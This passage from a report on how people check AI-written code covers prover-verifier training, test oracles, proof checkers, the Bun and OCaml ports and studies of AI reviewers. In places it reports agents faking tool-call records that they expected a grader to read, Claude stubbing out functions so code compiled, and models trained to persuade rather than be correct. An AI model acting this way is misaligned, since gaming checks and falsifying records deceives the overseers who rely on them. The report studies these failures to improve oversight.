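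A record is also good evidence only if the agent can't alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. Some of the agents expected a grader to read their records and tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 records contained clear signs of faked tool calls. It is safest for separate software to write the record and store it where the agent has no access.

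### Training models to be easy to check

Researchers at OpenAI tried to train models to write solutions that are easy to check. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the finding that people found a model's written solutions harder to check after it was trained only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems.

The researchers' remedy was a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The prover earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted when it played the "helpful" role, and for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted when it played the "sneaky" role. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and played another round, so that the prover's earlier tricks would stop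 working.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People working under time pressure also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the prover had trained only against a small model. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers. The method also relied on known answers to tell the verifier which solutions were right, and much software has no such answers.

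Later work on code has rewarded a simpler behaviour, making small edits. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) first trained a model to repair code with a reward for correctness alone. As training went on, the model fixed more bugs but also rewrote more of the surrounding code. Similarly, rewarding only right answers had made the mathematics solutions in 2024 harder to check.

Zhu and colleagues added the size of the edit to the reward. A repair that failed the tests scored −0.2, and one that passed scored:

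*reward = 0.1 − excess editing*

A working repair with an excess of 0.3 therefore scored no higher than a broken one. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and tested it on kinds of bug that were not in its training data. It fixed 78% of them with an average excess of 0.05. A version trained for correctness alone fixed 74% with an excess of 0.19.

Unlike the 2024 game, this training made the work easier to check without reducing accuracy, and the model's score on a general coding benchmark barely changed. But the researchers planted the bugs, so a very small edit was always enough, which suits a reward for small edits. On real bugs in Java programs, the trained model changed about a third fewer tokens and still fixed about 7% of the bugs. The smaller edits are encouraging, but a model that fixes so few bugs is weak evidence of how a strong agent would behave on a large feature.

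### Explanations that win approval

In the 2024 game, people also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. Similar training can teach a model either to write explanations that help readers find the truth or to hide its mistakes.

An agent's explanation of its code helps reviewers check it if they approve more of the correct changes and fewer of the faulty ones. If they approve more of both, the explanation may only be persuasive. Suppose reviewers see 80 correct changes and 20 faulty ones. Without an explanation, they approve 60 of the correct changes and 8 of the faulty ones. With a fluent explanation, they approve 72 and 14. Total approvals rise from 68 to 86, and the share of approved changes that are faulty rises from 12% to 16%.

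Smyth and colleagues cite research by Wen and colleagues showing that training on human feedback can improve a model's ability to convince evaluators more than its ability to do the task. In a study by Ferdowsi and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues cite, one participant relied on a short code comment that described behaviour the code didn't have.

Merge rates can't tell us which effect is stronger in practice, since either one could raise them.

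An agent's explanation is more likely to help when it gives the reviewer something to test. "Handles all refund cases" sounds reassuring but gives the reviewer no specific test to run. A reviewer can test "Cancelling a 30-euro order returns 30 euros to the card" in a minute and easily find out if it is false. However, the agent chooses which claims to make, so a reviewer who tests only those could miss a fault elsewhere.

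Estes and colleagues plan an experiment that could show whether information about an agent's work helps reviewers judge a change or just persuades them to approve it. Reviewers will see the diff alone, the full record of the agent's work, or a short summary of the evidence in that record. The researchers will mainly measure how often reviewers approve incorrect changes, and will also record how long each review takes.

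## Large changes that can be checked without reading every line

Claim C, that a very large change saves little or no time, assumes that someone has to read the change. For some work, a person can confirm the result in minutes, no matter how much code produced it. The time needed for checking then depends much more on the quality of the oracle (the means of telling whether the result is correct) than on the number of lines.

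### Answers that are easy to check

Suppose you need to find two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,051. You could try dividing by each prime number in turn, which succeeds on the 23rd attempt, at 83. A quicker method is to notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Whichever method you use, anyone can check the answer in a few seconds by multiplying 83 by 97.

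Factoring a large number takes far more effort than checking the factors. In 1991, the company RSA Security published a list of numbers for people to factor, as a test of the encryption method it sold. On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one of them, the 896-bit (270-digit) RSA-896, with Claude's help. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics chips, and the run took ten days and about 30 years of chip time. That is equivalent to roughly 1,100 chips running nonstop for the ten days. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the chips would otherwise have been idle.

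*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), the post announcing the factorization, contains little more than the number and its two 135-digit factors. A laptop can check the result almost instantly by multiplying the factors. You can even check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391.

The factors can be checked without knowing how they were found. Earlier that month, Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a slightly smaller number. Scientific American reported that he had given hardly any details of his method beyond a possibly joking reference to pencil and paper, but his factors were just as easy to confirm.

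However, the multiplication checks only the answer, not the program. Weis's code could contain bugs that would make it fail on the next number. This doesn't matter to someone who only wanted these two factors, but it would to someone who wanted to publish the code for others to use. Most programmers are in the second position, because their programs have to work on inputs nobody has seen yet.

For a program, the time a person spends checking with an oracle is roughly:

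*building the oracle + running it + examining what it can't check*

If a good oracle already exists and covers nearly everything, all three terms can be small even for a million lines.

### The old program as an oracle

When programmers translate a program into another language, they can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. Suppose the online shop rewrites the code that calculates what customers owe. The shop has 200,000 past orders on file, so a computer can run them all through both versions and list every order where the totals differ, without anyone having to work out the right total for each order.

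If the totals always match, the programmer can estimate how often the new version might still go wrong. If a fraction p of orders would come out differently, the chance of seeing no difference in N randomly chosen orders is (1 − p)^N. That chance is below 5% when p is more than about 3/N. With 200,000 matching orders, the programmer can be 95% confident that fewer than about one order in 67,000 would differ. The formula does not include the number of lines, so the estimate is the same for 500 lines or 50,000.

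Comparing the old and new programs' results on past orders is a reliable check only if future orders resemble past ones. A new tax rule or a customer trying to cheat the shop could produce orders unlike any on file. The comparison also treats the old program's mistakes as correct. If the old code subtracts a discount twice when it works out free delivery, a faithful translation will repeat the mistake and pass, while a corrected version will be flagged as different.

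Andreas Kling used this kind of comparison for Ladybird, a web browser under development. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Willison, 2026) describes how Kling had Claude Code and Codex translate parts of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. He required the two versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. The port came to about 25,000 lines and took two weeks, where he would have expected months by hand, and he reported that it broke nothing that had worked before. Kling chose the order of the work and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts.

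### Bun's million-line change

A much larger port followed in May. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Anthropic has owned it since December 2025. Jarred Sumner created it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Mistakes in releasing memory kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, so Sumner had agents translate the whole program into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and that the diff added 1,009,272.

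Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, then tested the rules on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. They translated all the code before any of it could run, because Sumner thought moving it piece by piece would add too much temporary code. They then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, got the simplest commands to start, and worked through the failing tests.

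Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on either version. Willison (2026) points out that the tests could therefore serve as a conformance suite, a set of tests that any version of a program has to pass. On Linux, the suite contains 60,624 tests that make almost 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner merged the port after 11 days, once every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that none were being skipped.

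At 0.2 minutes a line, reading the diff once would have taken about 3,400 hours, or 84 working weeks. Sumner estimates that writing the port by hand would have taken three engineers a year, or roughly 6,000 hours, so reading every line would have used more than half the time saved on writing. The tests were not the only check, because Sumner read a lot of the Rust code next to the Zig original and AI reviewers examined every change.

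Checking continued after the merge. Bun (2026) dates the first stable release in Rust to 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, complains that this was the longest gap between stable releases since 2022 and that Sumner repeatedly announced release dates and missed them. The release also contained many new features and fixes, so we don't know how much of the delay the port caused.

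The port seems to have saved time even if five people spent all 14 weeks only checking it. That would be 70 working weeks, compared with about 150 to write it by hand. Claim C would be true of Bun only if Sumner's estimate were more than twice the real figure. That is possible, since he works for Anthropic and was describing its model, but it would be a large error for someone who knows the program so well. The agents' work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

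The example depends heavily on Bun already having a test suite. If people had first had to write its 60,624 tests, at ten minutes each, that alone would have taken about 10,000 hours, longer than writing the port by hand. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* concludes that repeating this requires an extremely good test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work.

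### What Bun's tests missed

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) questions why Bun's tests would be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed code when they had failed to catch so many bugs in the Zig version. Kelley, who created Zig, also disputes Sumner's account of how thoroughly Bun's team had tested that version.

The port could be checked without reading every line partly because the tests and the Rust compiler catch different faults. Many of the old bugs were memory errors that occurred only in rare circumstances, which tests easily miss but the compiler can often rule out. The tests were meant to show that the new version did the same things as the old one. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port on similar grounds, as a careful procedure with many separate checks rather than a single prompt.

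But Kelley was right that the tests would miss things. By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, or about one for every 28,000 lines of Zig, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code did necessary work inside a check. Rust removes such checks from the version that customers receive, so the work was skipped there but still ran in the version that programmers use for testing.

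In another case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This lowered the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the limit. A person comparing the two files might have noticed the wrong number immediately, while a test would have needed more than a quarter of a million file names to catch the error.

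The compiler's protection also has gaps. Rust lets programmers mark passages as "unsafe", which allows operations the compiler can't check, and in July about 4% of Bun's Rust code was in such passages. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* summarises a bug report in which one such passage let supposedly safe code read memory the program had already released. The report concerned an unfinished version, and Bun now runs Miri, a tool that looks for such faults, on a growing part of its code.

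Nineteen known regressions may be acceptable in a port that, by Sumner's count, fixed 128 bugs. Most of them were only a nuisance in a tool that developers can update within days. The same rate would be much harder to accept in software that controls a medical device.

### Forty thousand lines of OCaml

OCaml's runtime manages memory and supports every OCaml program while it runs. *A line-by-line translation of the OCaml runtime from C to Rust* (Bacarella, 2026), a post on OCaml's forum, describes how Claude translated all 71 of the runtime's C files in about seven days. Bacarella used a single agent and did not try to review the roughly 40,000 lines, which would have taken 133 hours at the speed assumed above.

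Bacarella's method was almost the opposite of Sumner's. A switch for each file let the build use either the C or the Rust version, so the runtime never stopped working. After converting each file, the agent ran the full test suite and committed the change. If an obscure bug turns up later, someone can search the commit history for the file that introduced it.

The port passed the OCaml compiler's own tests, which Bacarella had not changed. It also passed a stricter check, in which the compiler built itself, the result built the compiler again, and the two copies were identical. Early on, a test crashed, and Claude kept translating because it assumed the C version crashed too. A person had to insist that the crash was new. Claude also swapped some constants and misnumbered some lists of values, but the tests generally exposed these mistakes quickly.

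Bacarella didn't expect OCaml's developers to adopt the port, which breaks their policy on AI contributions. A critic in the same thread asked what value there was in code "no human has actually looked at". The critic would have started by asking what OCaml could gain from Rust and which parts of the old design were worth keeping. The critic also described a memory leak in other OCaml code, which a model had reported was fine. A person found the leak only by looking at how OCaml works internally.

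An oracle makes it easy to check that a translation works, but it is hard to tell from test results whether the translation is worth having. Bacarella thinks the Rust version is, if anything, slightly less safe than the C. About 2,000 lines contain the word "unsafe", mostly to mark risky operations that the C version performs too. The interpreter also needed 44% more processor cycles in the version that uses only stable Rust features. OCaml's maintainers would have had to maintain a second runtime for little benefit.

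Bacarella also asks in the post whether readers would trust the same port more if a person had spent two years writing it by hand. Many of us would, even though the tests would have been the same, because that person would understand the code and could answer questions about it.

### Proof checkers

A mathematical proof can cover every input to a program, while a test tries only some. A proof checker is a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows the rules of logic. Lean, one of the most widely used, does this in a small part called the kernel. An AI can produce a proof of any length by any method. If the kernel accepts it, people don't need to read the steps, but they still have to trust the kernel and read the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses and any assumptions.

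Two recent results show how much time this can save. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI (October 2026) announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version existed the next day. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, with Lean versions, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Eisele attributes Anthropic's proof to a research version of Claude. Roughly, the theorem is that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers, has no efficient formula built from additions and multiplications. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the late 1970s.

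Someone still has to read the statement carefully. VP and VNP are two collections of formulas. If the Lean definition of VP mistakenly left it empty, the two collections would differ for a trivial reason, and the kernel would accept a worthless proof. Experts can check a definition like this much faster than a long proof, and mathematicians agreed on the definitions for famous problems decades ago. Lean can also list the assumptions behind a theorem, which exposes any step the author assumed without proof.

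Mathematicians may still want to read the proof to learn why the theorem is true. They can do that after accepting the theorem, so it doesn't delay anyone who wants to use the result.

### Verified software

Programmers can use the same approach for code. In Dafny, a language designed for this, they state what must be true before and after each piece of code runs. For a gift card payment, they could require that the amount is at least zero and no more than the balance, and promise that the new balance equals the old one minus the amount. A test might show that spending 30 euros from a 50-euro card leaves 20, while Dafny tries to prove that the promise holds for every permitted balance and payment.

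A verifier such as Dafny's often needs hints, especially about loops. For code that adds up a list of prices, one useful hint is that, after each step, the running total equals the sum of the prices so far. Such hints have traditionally made verified software slow and expensive to write. Agents can now supply most of them, at least on benchmarks. Vaughan's *The Verification Inversion* describes AxDafny, a 2026 system by Breen and colleagues in which an AI writes code and hints, runs Dafny's verifier, and uses the error messages to try again. It succeeded on 92.7% of DafnyBench, a set of programs for Dafny to verify, 6.5 percentage points better than earlier methods.

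A wrong hint can waste computer time, but it can't make Dafny accept a false promise, so nobody has to review the hints. Very large changes work best here, because an agent could add 5,000 lines of hints without giving people more to read.

DafnyBench programs come with specifications, though, which few real projects have. Breen and colleagues also found that passing the verifier and passing tests measure different things. A specification for sorting a list might require only that the result be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it but fail any test that sorts a non-empty list.

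A proof also covers only what the specification describes. The promise about gift card balances holds for one payment at a time, so, like the 20-euro test, it would miss two people spending the same card at once. A better specification could include simultaneous payments, but only if someone thinks of them.

### What a passed check leaves to people

*The Verification Horizon*, a paper by AI researchers on the Qwen Team that Vaughan summarises, argues that every check only approximates what people want. Requirements leave things out, and training a model to pass a check can widen the gap between passing it and doing what people meant. The paper concludes that no fixed check will keep working as models improve. Vaughan goes further, writing that a test suite good enough for human programmers is almost certainly inadequate for a current agent. That seems too strong, given how well Bun's tests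 held up, but the problem did occur during Bun's port. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty ones that compiled but did nothing.

Tests are weaker evidence if the agent could see them while it worked, and weaker still if it wrote them. One research system for translating C programs into Rust passed all the tests it received, but only 62% to 92% of separate tests it never saw. This gap suggests that a team should withhold some tests from the agent and run them only at the end. Tests that outsiders wrote for their own purposes are also useful. In October, Bun released a type checker (a tool that finds mismatched kinds of data in code) ported from Microsoft's. Sumner (2026) reports in *Bun v1.4.3* that the checker passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests, which the language's developers maintain.

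An existing oracle helps less with new features. The reviewer can't use the shop's old program to check how gift cards behave, because it never supported them, but can still use it to check that orders without gift cards cost the same as before. If that comparison covers most of a 1,000-line change, the reviewer can concentrate on the few hundred lines that do something new.

Security is harder to test than ordinary behaviour, because an attacker looks for inputs that nobody expected. Suppose the agent numbers the shop's gift cards 1001, 1002, 1003 and so on. Payments and refunds work and all the tests pass, but a customer with one card can guess the code of the next and spend someone else's money. A reviewer who reads the ten lines that create the codes could notice this in a minute. Bun's team has relied partly on fuzz testing to find unexpected inputs that cause problems. By July it had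 run Bun's parsers, which read code and data files, 100 billion times on generated inputs, which led to about 15 pull requests.

Speed is easier to check, but someone has to measure it. The OCaml port passed its tests with the slower interpreter, and Bacarella found the difference by running benchmarks.

### The argument for not reading code

Some programmers have concluded that they should stop reading code altogether. Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, treats "I will not read a line of this code" as a rule and designs the other checks around it. Martin doesn't read the tests line by line either, but does decide what the software has to do and tries the finished product as a user would. One model writes the code and others review it, and automatic rules block common faults.

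For a service that reports live American football scores, Martin would ask whether the scores match what is happening on the field, whether answers arrive within 200 milliseconds, and whether any passwords leak into the logs. The first is easy to check because anyone watching the game knows the score. The last is much harder because a password might leak only during an unusual error, which a user trying out the service may never trigger.

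Martin's best argument is that reading code never guaranteed it was correct. Human reviewers have always missed bugs, and in Martin's experience they spent much of their time on style. If agents can locate and fix a fault within minutes of its discovery, an occasional fault also does less harm than it used to. This argument is reasonable when a fault only causes a short outage, but fixing the code doesn't recover stolen customer data.

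Martin admits that it isn't yet safe to stop reading code and accepts some extra faults in return for speed. People also used review to learn how a program works and to keep up with what colleagues were building, and Martin thinks teams will have to find other ways to do this. Martin also hasn't fully solved how to keep the requirements accurate at the new pace, and expects this to be the next bottleneck. If that is right, the slow step will still be human work, but the time it takes will depend on the number of decisions in a change rather than the number of lines.

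The strongest objection concerns upkeep. Two days after the Bun port was merged, Liu (2026) warned that it contained 6,755 commits that no human had fully read. Months later, an engineer might have to diagnose a strange failure in a system that nobody has ever understood, and it would be little help to know that the code passed every test on the day it was merged.

Sumner replies that the Rust code follows the Zig so closely that anyone who understood the old version understands the new one. This is a good answer for a translation, where people had already worked out the design, but it wouldn't apply to a million lines of new features. It may also apply less to Bun each month. Piirainen counted 15,800 commits in one month from Bun's main bot and 790 from Sumner, and more than 5,000 open pull requests. The people who knew the Zig version will understand less and less of Bun's code unless they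 keep reading it, so Bun's upkeep increasingly depends on agents' ability to find and fix faults in code that no person knows well.

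## Using a second model as the reviewer

When there is no reliable test of whether a change is correct and nobody has time to read it, a team can ask a second model to review it. The model's judgment may be wrong, unlike a proof checker's result. Whether the review saves time depends on how often the model is wrong and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### How an AI reviewer works

An AI reviewer usually starts when someone opens a pull request. It receives the diff and the description, often with the original request and the team's coding rules. Simple reviewers read only this material, while more capable ones can also open other files and run commands. In the online shop example, a more capable reviewer might search for every place that handles refunds, find one that ignores gift card balances, and write a short test that cancels an order paid for with a gift card.

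Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a reviewer made up of several agents that look for bugs in parallel, check each suspected bug to filter out false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and produces one overview comment and notes on specific lines.

After a review, the agent that wrote the code can fix the problems and ask for another review. One Claude Code pull request went through more than fifty rounds this way overnight. A person can also read the comments and decide what to do, or the team can let software merge low-risk changes that the reviewer accepts. At OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025).

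It isn't clear how much surrounding code a reviewer should see. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI's reviewer did much better with access to the whole repository than with the diff alone. But in *SWE-PRBench* (2026), models that received more surrounding code got worse at spotting problems that depended on it. The results may differ because OpenAI's reviewer can search for the code it needs, while the benchmark gives each model a fixed selection.

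### Missed faults and false alarms

A reviewer misses a fault when it accepts a faulty change, and raises a false alarm when it rejects a correct one. Suppose an agent submits 100 changes, of which 20 are faulty, and a person needs half an hour to read each one, or 50 hours for all of them. The team has a person read only the changes an AI reviewer rejects, and merges the rest. We assume the person catches every fault in the changes they read.

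| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes it accepts | 50% | 20% |
| Correct changes it rejects | 5% | 50% |
| Changes a person reads | 14 | 56 |
| Reading time | 7 hours | 28 hours |
| Faults merged | 10 | 4 |
| Total if a merged fault costs 2 hours | 27 hours | 36 hours |
| Total if a merged fault costs 5 hours | 57 hours | 48 hours |
| Total if a merged fault costs 10 hours | 107 hours | 68 hours |

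If a merged fault costs two hours, as it might on the shop's help pages, both reviewers save time and the lenient one saves more. At five hours, only the strict one saves time. At ten hours, which is plausible for refunds, the person should read everything. People miss faults too, so the table somewhat understates how well the AI reviewers compare.

Developers can, to some extent, choose which of these mistakes a reviewer makes more often. In 2024, OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* described CriticGPT, a model that criticises code, and a way to adjust how aggressively it searched for problems. A more aggressive search finds more real bugs but also reports more that don't exist. According to ZenML, OpenAI chose to limit false alarms in its later reviewer so that developers would keep trusting it.

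An AI reviewer saves no reading time if the team still reads every change. It may catch faults that people would have missed, but someone has to check its comments.

### How common AI review is

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and managers in the US and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code those agents wrote, and 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review, sponsored the survey.

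These organisations mostly seem to use AI review in addition to human review. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what the AI reviewer flags. More respondents said review had slowed down since they adopted AI (38%) than said it had sped up (25%), which fits Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews took longer.

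Records from open-source projects show much less human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). Of these, 20,621 had no recorded review and another 7,625 had reviews only from AI, so 84% had no recorded human review. Among the pull requests with any recorded review, 59% had only AI reviewers, 10% had only human ones and 31% had both (the paper's text misprints this as 40%).

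The researchers warn that maintainers may inspect a change without leaving a comment, so the share that nobody read may be lower than 84%. The figure is also weak evidence of how people treat agents in particular, because in repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, the share without recorded human participation was almost the same, at 69.9% for agents' pull requests and 69.2% for people's.

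Most AI reviews of agents' work come from the product that wrote the code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found AI reviews on 248,641 of 2.8 million agent pull requests, or 8.8%. This count is a minimum because it includes only reviews with a recognisable signature. In 84% of the reviewed pull requests, the same product wrote and reviewed the code, as when GitHub's Copilot reviews a change by Copilot. The writer and reviewer may still have been different models, because one product can run several.

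### Merge rates after AI review

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied 3,109 pull requests with review comments. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 that had comments only from automated reviewers and 68.4% of the 1,176 that had comments only from people. Both groups exclude pull requests that a reviewer had formally approved or sent back for changes.

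This gap doesn't show that AI reviewers are worse at finding faults. A maintainer who comments on a pull request is already interested in it, whereas a bot comments on everything, including changes that nobody wants. Pull requests in the AI-only group were also twice as likely to still be open (20% compared with 10%), so some may have been waiting for a person.

The paper attributes part of the gap to irrelevant comments. Among the 98 AI-reviewed pull requests that closed without merging, 60% had mostly irrelevant comments, based largely on a keyword check. But the researchers didn't count irrelevant comments on merged pull requests, which may have had just as many. The most common reviewer in the sample of 98 was GitHub's security scanner, which isn't meant to judge a whole change.

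### More effort or a different model

Experiments on code with known faults measure accuracy more directly. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude models review 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python framework for building websites. All had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. The reviewers could read the repository and run their own tests. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

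| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low effort | 67% | 6% | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 47% | 6% | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | 12.0 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, low effort | 78% | 6% | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 64% | 20% | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

Opus cost twice as much at medium effort as at low and caught 11 more wrong patches, but at high effort it caught only one more than at medium. Haiku, a much smaller model, benefited from high effort, catching 27 of the wrong patches, compared with 29 for Opus at medium, for about 8% of the cost. Switching models therefore saved far more money than lowering the effort, although the experiment was too small to show that the two models are equally accurate at these settings. Sonnet 5.5, the third model, accepted 49% of the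 wrong patches at high effort.

The reviewers may be better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not require what the failing test checks, so accepting them could have been reasonable. That judgment came from Opus 5.5, one of the models being tested, and no person confirmed it. Of the six patches where the requirement was clear, Opus at medium or high effort accepted only one.

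A review's comments can also be more useful than its verdict. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer had described the defect. A team that lets software act on the verdict alone would lose that information.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten current models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, as reviewers. Each judged 2,180 pieces of finished work, half of them wrong. They were right 53% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. Seven lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong work, while three strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct work.

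Both experiments used faults that had survived earlier checks. The agents in the BOBA study had tested their work and judged it finished. A reviewer would probably catch a larger share of the faults in untested code, but a team that already runs tests needs a reviewer mainly for the faults those tests miss.

False alarms take less of people's time if an agent deals with them. Cuadron and Gupta randomly told agents that correct work had failed, and about 98% of the needless repairs left the work passing. But the agents needed someone or something to tell them about real failures, and the AI reviewers did this poorly.

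### Giving the reviewer something to check

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, argue that a reviewer needs evidence that settles the question, not just more to read. In one of their examples, an agent had to make a Django setting reject anything other than true or false. It added a check and a test, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so the check still accepted 1. The diff looks right, but running the code with 1 reveals the bug.

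Six models, mostly older or smaller ones, reviewed 122 patches by GPT-5.4. Given organised but unverified notes, GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the defective patches but also rejected 62% of the acceptable ones. Given the official test results, it caught every defective patch and rejected no acceptable ones. With the same results, Llama 3.1, a small model, did almost as well, but a version of Qwen nine times its size still rejected 47% of the acceptable patches.

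The official test results nearly give the reviewer the answer, because the same tests decided which patches counted as defective. The experiment therefore mainly shows that a small model can usually act on decisive evidence. A team reviewing a new feature has no such tests and must produce the evidence itself.

The researchers tried this by having a model write a test for each patch. They kept the test only if it failed on the old code, and let a small reviewer model decide any cases still unsettled. This system caught 76% of the defective patches but rejected 66% of the acceptable ones. Most of the false alarms came from the small reviewer, so a stronger one might do better.

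The generated tests were much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. When a test still failed after the patch, the patch was defective 82% of the time. When it passed, the patch was acceptable only 30% of the time, barely above the 26% rate for all patches. A team could reasonably send a change back because of one failing test, but shouldn't approve it because of one passing test.

### Shared blind spots

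In the gift card example, the agent wrongly assumed that customers could use each card only once. A reviewer built on the same model would read the same request and might make the same assumption. A reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the writer, but similar models may make similar mistakes.

The results from Shen and colleagues give a rough idea of how often two models miss the same faults. Of 55 wrong patches, Opus at medium effort accepted 47% and Haiku at high effort accepted 51%. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept about 24% (0.47 × 0.51), or 13 patches, but both accepted 21. Rejecting every patch that either model rejected would therefore catch 34 wrong patches. That is a useful improvement on the 29 Opus caught alone, but fewer than the 42 expected if their mistakes were independent. Some of the 21 patches both models accepted may have been acceptable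 after all.

Models from different companies may overlap less in the errors they miss. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documents written by Claude. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7%. But that pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's skill at reviewing rather than from using two different models. Song also couldn't verify the records of the Claude reviews.

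Using a reviewer model from a different company doesn't make its mistakes independent of the coding model's, either. Song cites research by Kim and colleagues, who found on one leaderboard that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, so shared blind spots may become a bigger problem as models improve.

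A weaker reviewer can do harm even if it is a different model from the one that wrote the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code but could return a corrected version.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
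| Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

These are the shares of problems solved. GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts but often broke correct programs by Opus. Opus was most useful as the writer of the program, which solved slightly more problems than having it review GPT-5.5's drafts and cost about half as much. A reviewer would be less likely to break correct programs if it could only comment, or if it had to run its corrected version before replacing the original.

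### Whether AI reviewers weaken on large diffs

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) found that AI reviewers become much less accurate as diffs grow. It measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a reviewer finds more of the faults and when more of its comments are right. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.66 on diffs under ten lines and 0.04 on diffs over 150 lines. If AI reviewers stayed accurate on very large diffs, they would be a strong objection to claim C, that a very large change saves little or no time.

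Size probably explains only part of this. The short diffs contained familiar bugs the researchers had planted, while the long ones came from real projects. The researchers also located the real bugs automatically, from the lines a fix had changed, so they may have counted some good comments as wrong. One author works for a company that sells AI review.

In Anthropic's own use, its AI reviewer found more issues in large pull requests than in small ones, but fewer per line. It found something in 84% of pull requests over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of those under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. That is at most 7.5 issues per 1,000 lines in the large changes and at least 10 in the small ones. As with the old Cisco data on human reviewers, either the reviewer missed more in large changes or those changes had fewer faults per line. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of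 the findings as incorrect, which suggests few false alarms but doesn't show how many faults the reviewer missed.

Researchers could test whether an AI reviewer misses more in long diffs by hiding the same fault in a short diff and a long one. Until then, a team that wants an AI review of a 5,000-line change could have the model review each part separately and also the whole change. Reviewing only the parts could miss faults in how they interact, such as one function passing an amount in cents to another that expects euros.

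### Sorting the queue

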